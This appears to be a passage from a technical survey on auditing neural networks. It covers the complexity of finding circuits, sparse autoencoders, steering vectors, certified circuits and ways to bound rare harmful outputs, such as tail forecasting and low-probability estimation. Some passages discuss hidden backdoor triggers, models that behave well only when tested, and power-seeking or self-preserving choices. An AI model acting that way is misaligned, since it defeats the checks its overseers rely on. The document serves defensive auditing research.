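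Exact methods exist. Once we fix which ReLUs are on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard algorithms can check quickly. But 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. Verification programs rule out most patterns early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that in practice these programs often compute only bounds on the output. This is faster, but if the bounds are too wide, the auditor doesn't get an answer.

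### Explaining one decision

An auditor may only want to know why the network gave one particular answer. Suppose a recommendation depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about a request, such as whether the user mentions travel. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study questions of this kind:

- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change for the recommendation to change?
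- What is the smallest set of facts that settles the recommendation, whatever the other facts are? They call this a minimum *sufficient reason*.
- If some of the facts are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to the sponsor?

The paper compares ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model: linear classifiers, which add up a score and compare it with a threshold, and decision diagrams, which are slightly more general than decision trees.

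| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is roughly as hard as a search in which checking each candidate means solving a coNP-complete problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is this kind of search, because there are many sets of facts to try and each one needs a check over all the other facts.

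A linear classifier is easy to read because it has only one weight per fact, but the last row shows that such a model can still be hard to reason about exactly. Estimates help most with counting. For any of the three models, a modest random sample of completions is enough to estimate the share that leads to the sponsor to within about a percentage point.

### Finding the responsible part

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often look for *circuits*, small groups of neurons that account for some behaviour. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible groups. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find the right one in a multi-layer perceptron, a plain layered network. Multi-layer perceptrons also make up a large part of every standard language model.

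A circuit is *sufficient* if the network gives the same answer when all the other neurons are set to zero. A circuit is *necessary* if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. *Patching* means copying the activations of some neurons from one run of the network into another, to see whether the second run then gives the first run's answer. Each question has a local version, about known inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

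| Question | Known inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | NP-complete, hard to approximate | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, hard to approximate |
| Number of sufficient circuits up to a given size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Fewest neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete, hard to approximate | NP-hard, hard to approximate |
| Fewest neurons that carry the answer when patched | NP-complete, hard to approximate | NP-hard, hard to approximate |
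| Smallest necessary circuit | NP-hard, hard to approximate | NP-hard, hard to approximate |
| Does the answer survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete, but tractable for small groups | coNP-hard, but tractable if the group and the input layer are both small |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |
| A patched circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |
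| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The smallest circuit is hard to approximate in several senses. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in size in percentage terms. Allowing the algorithm to fail with small probability, or on a few inputs, does not remove the difficulty, and neither does keeping the network shallow.

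The tractable questions are less demanding. Adolfi and colleagues require the auditor to know only one *breaking point*, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. The auditor can find one by listing the neurons in any order and testing shorter versions of the list, cut from the end. The full list reproduces the answer and the empty list does not, so at some length the list works but fails when it loses its last neuron. Repeatedly halving the gap between a length that works and a shorter one that fails finds this point in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons and about 30 for a billion. The resulting circuit may still contain most of the network.

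Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what existing tools achieve. A well-known automated method by Arthur Conmy and co-authors tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits with a breaking point. The gap between the local and global columns may also explain why some circuits match a model on the inputs researchers tested but fail on others.

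These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but say that the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often find circuits that are inconsistent with one another or fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Auditors can also apply the solvers that engineers use for logic puzzles to the NP-complete questions, and these solvers often work well on large practical cases.

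### Sparse autoencoders as fast guesses

Instead of looking for groups of neurons, an auditor can try to read off which concepts are active in the model. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, describes each token at each layer with 768 numbers. Many researchers suspect that such models represent far more than 768 *features*, by giving each feature its own direction in this space and using only a few at a time. The list of activations, y, is then a weighted sum of N directions:

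y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

The strengths x are latent variables, and nearly all of them are zero. Even if the auditor knows every direction, they must find which few features add up to y to recover the strengths. If 36 of 16,896 features are active, there are more than 10¹¹⁰ possible combinations. B. K. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest combination is NP-hard in general.

Some cases are easy here too. If the directions overlap little enough, *compressed sensing* can recover K active features out of N from roughly K log(N/K) measurements. For the numbers above, that is about 220 measurements, up to a constant factor, so 768 might be enough.

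A *sparse autoencoder* replaces the search with a single pass for each new input, which makes it a form of amortised inference. Its encoder multiplies the activations by a table of learned weights and sets negative results to zero, and its decoder estimates the original activations from the positive values that remain. Training adjusts both until the estimates are accurate and few features are active.

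O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse combination, even where compressed sensing can. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the encoder is right whenever one feature is active. Before the negative values become zero, it reads the correct strength for that feature and zero or less for all the others.
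2. Now activate two features at once. This part of the encoder is linear, so the new readings are the sums of the old ones. Each active feature gets its correct strength plus whatever the other feature contributed to its reading.
3. For both to be exactly right, these contributions must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so no feature can affect the reading of any other.
4. The encoder would then produce N independent readings from fewer than N numbers, which is impossible.

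Suppose three features have directions that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and can only have positive strengths. An encoder measures how far the activations point in each direction and sets negative values to zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the measurement gives (1, −½, −½), which correctly becomes (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, it gives (½, ½, −1), which becomes (½, ½, 0). These are half the true strengths, although a search for the best sparse combination would find (1, 1, 0). A "favours the sponsor" feature could therefore look weak to an auditor just because a related one is active at the same time.

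The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination in one pass. Earlier work shows that similar encoders can be right with high probability when the combinations are random, and the theorem's argument does not apply to encoders that have more layers or refine their answer repeatedly. In tests on artificial data with known features, encoders with an extra layer and methods that run a new search for each input generally recovered the features' strengths more accurately.

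It is less clear that better inference helps on GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues had one copy of a language model describe 500 features from each method and another copy use the descriptions to predict when each feature would be active. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for an encoder with an extra layer, but about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and a method that searches afresh. If the theorem's gap made features hard to interpret, the searching method should have scored well too, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not tuned it well enough.

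### Several right answers

Even with unlimited computation, the weights may support more than one description of what the model does. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no inputs, P and Q, and six components. The first component computes Q, the second and third compute P, the fourth and fifth compute "exactly one of P and Q", and the sixth is always no. The overall output is yes if an odd number of components give yes, which happens exactly when Q is true.

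The first component is a sufficient circuit by itself, which suggests that the network reads Q. The second and fourth are also sufficient, but only together, which suggests that the network compares P with a mixture of P and Q. Nothing in the weights makes either one the real mechanism, although we might prefer the smaller circuit. A method that removes one component at a time finds neither circuit. It discards the constant and then stops with five components, because removing any one of them changes the output.

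Something similar happens in language models. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. The paper describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

*Steering vectors* raise the same problem for directions. Adding a suitable vector v to a model's activations at one layer can change its answers, for example by making them more formal or polite. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this effect doesn't show that v is the model's own representation of the property. If this is right, an auditor who found a vector that made an assistant push the sponsor couldn't conclude from that alone that it was the model's own representation of the sponsor goal. For small changes,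 adding αv to the activations changes the output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v + v₀ has about the same effect as v but points in a different direction.

The argument is sound if such a v₀ exists and works for every prompt, but the paper does not check this. There may be very few such vectors at the last layer, since most of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested used essentially their full width. Earlier layers could well ignore more vectors.

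The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three traits: formality, politeness and humour. Adding a random perpendicular component to the steering vector barely changed the scores. Random perpendicular vectors on their own reached 95.6 to 101.5% of the original vector's score, which the paper summarises as 95 to 100% of its effect.

That last result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since a vector that the later layers ignore should have no effect on its own. A more likely explanation is that steering hardly changed the scores, which mostly counted marker words, so any vector would have done equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that some scores were close to the top of the scale.

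They also compared the output scores directly. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length shifted them by 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector, with an average of 0.70. But geometry alone predicts about 0.71 for a layer that ignores nothing, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. With other kinds of prompts, the difference between the original and altered vectors grew to between 0.21 and 0.63 standard deviations. It remains plausible that steering directions are not unique, but these experiments add little support. A working steering vector shows that its direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

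### Circuits with guarantees

If the smallest or most faithful circuit is too hard to find, an auditor can look for one with a narrower property that a computer can certify. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's throughout a region of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of a given image. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than that distance. Starting from the full network, they remove each component that the program confirms is unnecessary.

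They compared this with the usual method, which checks only sampled inputs, on four small vision networks:

| Network's task | Sampled checks: time | Sampled checks: circuits that hold up | Certified: time | Certified: circuits that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 100% |
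| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 100% |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger (for example, 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10), but finding them took thousands of times as long because each removal involves a verification problem. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only the chosen regions, so it would not cover a trigger that looks nothing like the auditor's starting images.

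The same work gives a way to prove that a circuit is close to the smallest possible. Call a group of components a *blocking set* if every working circuit must include at least one of them. The size of the smallest set of components that includes a member of every known blocking set is then a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. This requires a standard of agreement under which adding components never makes a working circuit fail, and Hadad and colleagues give conditions that ensure it. Some of their circuits matched the lower limit exactly, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

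Adding or removing a few examples of a behaviour can change which circuit a method finds. To certify circuits against such changes, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun the method 1,000 times, giving each example a 60% chance of being deleted in each run. They keep only components that appear in more than 95% of runs, with an allowance for sampling error.

The guarantee holds if one example is replaced, but not if two are. Any one example is missing from 60% of the runs, so replacing it can change at most 40% of them. A component that was in 95% of runs therefore stays in at least 55%, a majority. Two examples are both missing from only 36% of runs, so replacing them could change up to 64%, and the component could lose its majority. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would protect against 59 replacements, but the method would then need a very large set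 of examples to start with.

On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than the ordinary ones with no loss of accuracy. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as running the original method once, so it can handle larger models than verification can. But stability does not prove that a circuit explains the model. An auditor needs a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes too, but in the image tests, circuits reached 94% accuracy on a set of difficult photographs where the full network reached 7%. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

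### Understanding as a shorter proof

Circuits are hard to judge partly because it is unclear what counts as understanding a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests as a test that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The models solve the task in two steps. They first give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37. They then copy whatever they attend to.

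Each proof combines a computation on the weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken idea of how the model works leads to a weak but still valid bound.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its parts and check each one exhaustively ("cubic") | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
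| Also use the explanation of how the parts work ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the exhaustive check because the model largely ignores the order of the numbers. The proof only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses worst-case assumptions for the rest. The accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower than the exhaustive check's. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is a further 25 points lower.

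The bound weakens because the explanation leaves small, apparently random interactions unaccounted for, and a proof must hold even if their effects all add up in the worst direction. If 100 leftover terms each have a size of 0.1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof must allow for 10. With cruder limits on these leftovers, proofs of about the same length as the sub-cubic one establish an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of unexplained noise as a key obstacle, and it would be worse in a network with more layers.

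Average accuracy is also a weak guarantee against hidden behaviour, because a backdoor can consist of a wrong answer on a single input. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that supported this work, doubts that proofs will ever scale to large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes *heuristic explanations*, which treat the unexplained parts as random noise until someone points out a pattern in them. In the example with 100 leftovers, the estimate would allow for a sum of about 1. For the same small transformers, such an explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

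ARC scores an explanation in bits by adding the number of coincidences it relies on to the surprise that remains once one accepts it. For example, a network of logic gates with eight inputs might output "true" for all 256 settings. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits of surprise. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This adds 1 bit for the explanation but lowers the total to about 107. Another is that the lower half of the network is the exact negation of the upper half. This leaves no surprise, and the total is 23 bits.

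Here the best explanation is also a proof, but in general it won't be, and an estimate of this kind can change whenever someone finds more structure. A carefully hidden backdoor is structure that looks like noise until someone finds it, so ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the model during training, when the process that would create the backdoor can still be observed.

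## How small can the probability of a rare harmful behaviour be shown to be?

With tests alone, an auditor can show that a harmful behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3/n of a model's uses, where n is the number of independent tests that found nothing. To show that the rate is much lower, the auditor must extrapolate from the tests or reason from the model's weights, and neither method yet gives a guarantee for a real language model.

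### What clean tests prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each use. The chance that it never misbehaves in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no test shows misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

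Showing that the rate of a harmful behaviour is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no harmful behaviour. Even then, the expected number of cases in a billion uses could be as high as 1,000. An auditor who runs as many tests as there will be uses, and sees no harmful behaviour, can only show that the expected number of cases is at most about three. Showing that the chance of even one case in a billion uses is at most 5% would take about 58 billion such tests.

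Passing n clean tests also barely changes the probability that a model has a hidden fault if the fault would show up much less than once in n uses. For example, if the prior probability of a fault is 1%, 3 million clean tests reduce it to 0.05% for a fault that would show up once in a million uses, but only to 0.97% for one that would show up once in 100 million.

These limits assume that the tests are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. If an auditor writes 3,000 prompts and runs 1,000 slight variations of each, the 3 million results may in the worst case count as only 3,000 independent tests, which raises the limit to one in a thousand. If the classifier checking the outputs catches only 60% of the harmful ones, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

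The tests also have to resemble real use, which is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only in response to one odd style of prompt, which makes up one in 10 million test prompts. Three million tests have a 26% chance of including such a prompt. If somebody then posts the trick online and the style grows to one in a thousand real prompts, a billion uses would produce a million harmful answers.

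If no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the rate of harmful behaviour in deployment is at most k times the rate in testing. In this example k is 10,000, so an upper limit of one in a million in testing becomes 1% in deployment. If deployment includes inputs that could never occur in the tests, k is infinite and the tests give no limit. A model that behaves differently when tested is an extreme case of this.

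### Extrapolating from near misses

A model can come closer to failing some tests than others, even if it passes them all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures that have not happened yet. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 would almost certainly pass a single test with it, even though the query's elicitation probability is 0.01%.

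Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method estimates how high these will go:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of all test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
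4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law for the worst of n queries:

−ln p = (n × e^b)^(1/a)

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The base-10 logarithm of that probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and the power law predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the highest probability is 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

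The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions converge on one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is roughly linear in the score.

They tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024 and 100,000 generated queries per substance. They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

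| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method is clearly better, but it is not precise. Its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

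The third row of the table matters even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

The forecast can fail for several reasons. It depends on only ten data points, so another set of test queries could give quite a different line. The test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they did not study deployments whose queries differ in kind from the test queries. Measuring the elicitation probability for each query takes one pass through the model if the harmful output is a fixed sentence, but hundreds of samples if any harmful answer counts.

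A hidden trigger is worse for this method than any of these. If a model's elicitation probability is essentially zero on every query without a secret phrase, even queries that nearly match it, the ten highest scores from such queries provide no evidence of the trigger. Extrapolation works for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next.

### Probabilities too small to sample

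*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the problem without assuming that any test comes close to failing. The task, called *low-probability estimation*, is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, even when sampling would never find a case.

Extremely small probabilities matter partly because bounding them can protect against a change in the inputs. An auditor could use a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might meet in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest this as a way to catch a model that behaves well only in training. But the broader the distribution, the smaller the probabilities that matter. If some inputs are a billion times as common in deployment as in the broad distribution, then to keep the deployment rate below one in a million,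 the auditor must show that the rate under the broad distribution is below one in 10¹⁵.

The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of a particular kind, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens or Python code ending in a colon. The rare event occurred when the model ranked one particular target token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

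Two of the four methods use importance sampling, with proposal distributions that favour the rare event. The other two fit a distribution to the model's activations and estimate the probability from the tail of that distribution.

| Method | How it estimates the probability |
|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Favours tokens that raise the target's score, treating each position in the input separately |
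| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs |
| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

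Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats the two parts of each activation as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to expect a few occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and the estimate is wrong to the extent that they are.

The two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, performed best. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD came third, and GLD was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target.

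The ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton used a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have.

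In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed this adjustment and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same models and inputs, the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest targets, because they never found an input that produced the target. QLD avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

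Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the survivors and randomly nudges the copies, then repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If half survive each time, 30 stages are enough to reach a probability of about one in a billion.

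When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD beat it because QLD tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction. The new method's worst underestimates came from the distribution it fits to the activations, which can have the wrong shape in the extreme tail.

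These experiments all concern a single token, and a developer could block a harmful token. Real harms involve long answers or many actions. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and co-authors that partly addresses this by estimating how often a model gives a harmful full answer to one fixed prompt.

Importance sampling also has to find an example of the failure, and more computation may not be enough to find one. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit scrambled summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

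### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since made a much more general conjecture, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) proposes that anything one can estimate by running a neural network on random inputs can be estimated at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure.

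Understanding a model's structure can make it possible to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

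Three million samples is a little optimistic. A one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples, and if any of the three events never appears, the whole estimate is zero. That would happen in about three runs out of four. With 300 million samples, each probability would be accurate to about 10%, and this is still about 3 billion times fewer samples than 10¹⁸.

The estimate depends far more on the three conditions being independent than on the number of samples. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. So the evidence that they are independent has to come from the model's structure.

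A *mechanistic estimate* is deduced from the structure of the model, whereas sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose each input to a network consists of 100 yes-or-no values, and a rough analysis of the network's weights suggests an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 random inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator may check particular inputs but may not generalise from them, so it would count 1 for each of the 100 tested inputs and still 0 for the rest, giving an average of 100/2¹⁰⁰. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, which the estimator would need to give the right answer.

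**The conditions.** The full principle concerns a network M with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For each type of network there should be an estimator G, and for each setting of the weights an explanation π that is at most proportional in length to the weights. For any error tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

1. *Time.* It takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
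2. *Error.* Averaged over contexts, (G's estimate − the true average output)² ≤ ε² × (the variance of the output).
3. *Method.* It is mechanistic.

The time and error conditions describe what sampling achieves. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs, and if the output is yes half of the time, the typical error is half a percentage point.

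The context prevents cheating, because without it the explanation could just contain the answer. The explanation must be written before the context is picked at random, so it would need to contain a separate answer for every possible context, and there isn't room for them all.

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how an explanation could help. A circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs appears to have a 50% chance of outputting 1, but the true chance is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation is that only the first ten inputs affect the output, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 settings of those ten.

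An estimator that only matched sampling would be useless for rare events, because always answering zero already meets the error condition when an event's probability is below ε². ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, including those with no useful structure, would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle could be true even if this hope is wrong.

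**Train and explain.** The principle is only that a good explanation exists, and an auditor still has to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which every training algorithm should have a matching algorithm that builds the explanation during training, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition then applies on average over the random choices made during training. If explaining took as long as training, a developer would pay about twice as much for each model.

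Giving the explaining algorithm access to the training process is also meant to overcome cryptographic obfuscation of the weights, because the algorithm would have access to the structure before obfuscation hid it.

The explanation would probably be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Only the estimator has to use it, so finding one is a different goal from finding circuits that people can understand.

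### Random networks

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output without running it.

It works with *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm tracks them up to some order K:

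1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each table of weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula for weighted sums.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the ReLU with a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the results.
4. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulants, which are the average outputs.

A single ReLU shows why this can be faster than sampling. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within 0.001 by sampling typically takes about 340,000 runs.

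Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth and width n, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, and applies when the required error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

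The advantage grows for rare events. In one test on a network with four hidden layers, the event was a value in the last layer exceeding 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling would need over 6 million runs for the same accuracy. The algorithm beat all the alternatives until the probability fell almost to 2 in 100 million.

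These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Its accuracy guarantee is also an average over random networks, so its best guess could be far off for an unusual network, and trained networks are very unusual by this standard. A clean test, by contrast, gives an upper limit that holds for any model, as long as the tests match its use.

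Deep and narrow networks are an open problem even with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. The contest networks have 32 layers (jamesrahenry, *predicting a network without running*), well beyond the depth at which the published method starts to perform poorly.

### Trained networks

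The algorithm for random networks relies on each layer's activations staying close to a bell curve, so that low-order cumulants capture almost everything that matters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC hopes that an explanation could be used to identify the important ones and could be updated slightly at each training step.

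So far, this works only for tiny models. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has focused most on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
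| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network compares two numbers by multiplying each by a coefficient and checking which product is larger. The coefficients depend on which region the numbers fall in. In most regions the comparison is always right. In two regions the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network errs when the two numbers are almost the same. Calculating how often this happens gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as closely.

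This analysis checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers looked for meaningful parts instead. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. But most of the remaining neurons are densely connected, and the small errors in each approximation add up. Although the researchers could build a 99% accurate network by hand from what they had learned, they could not estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

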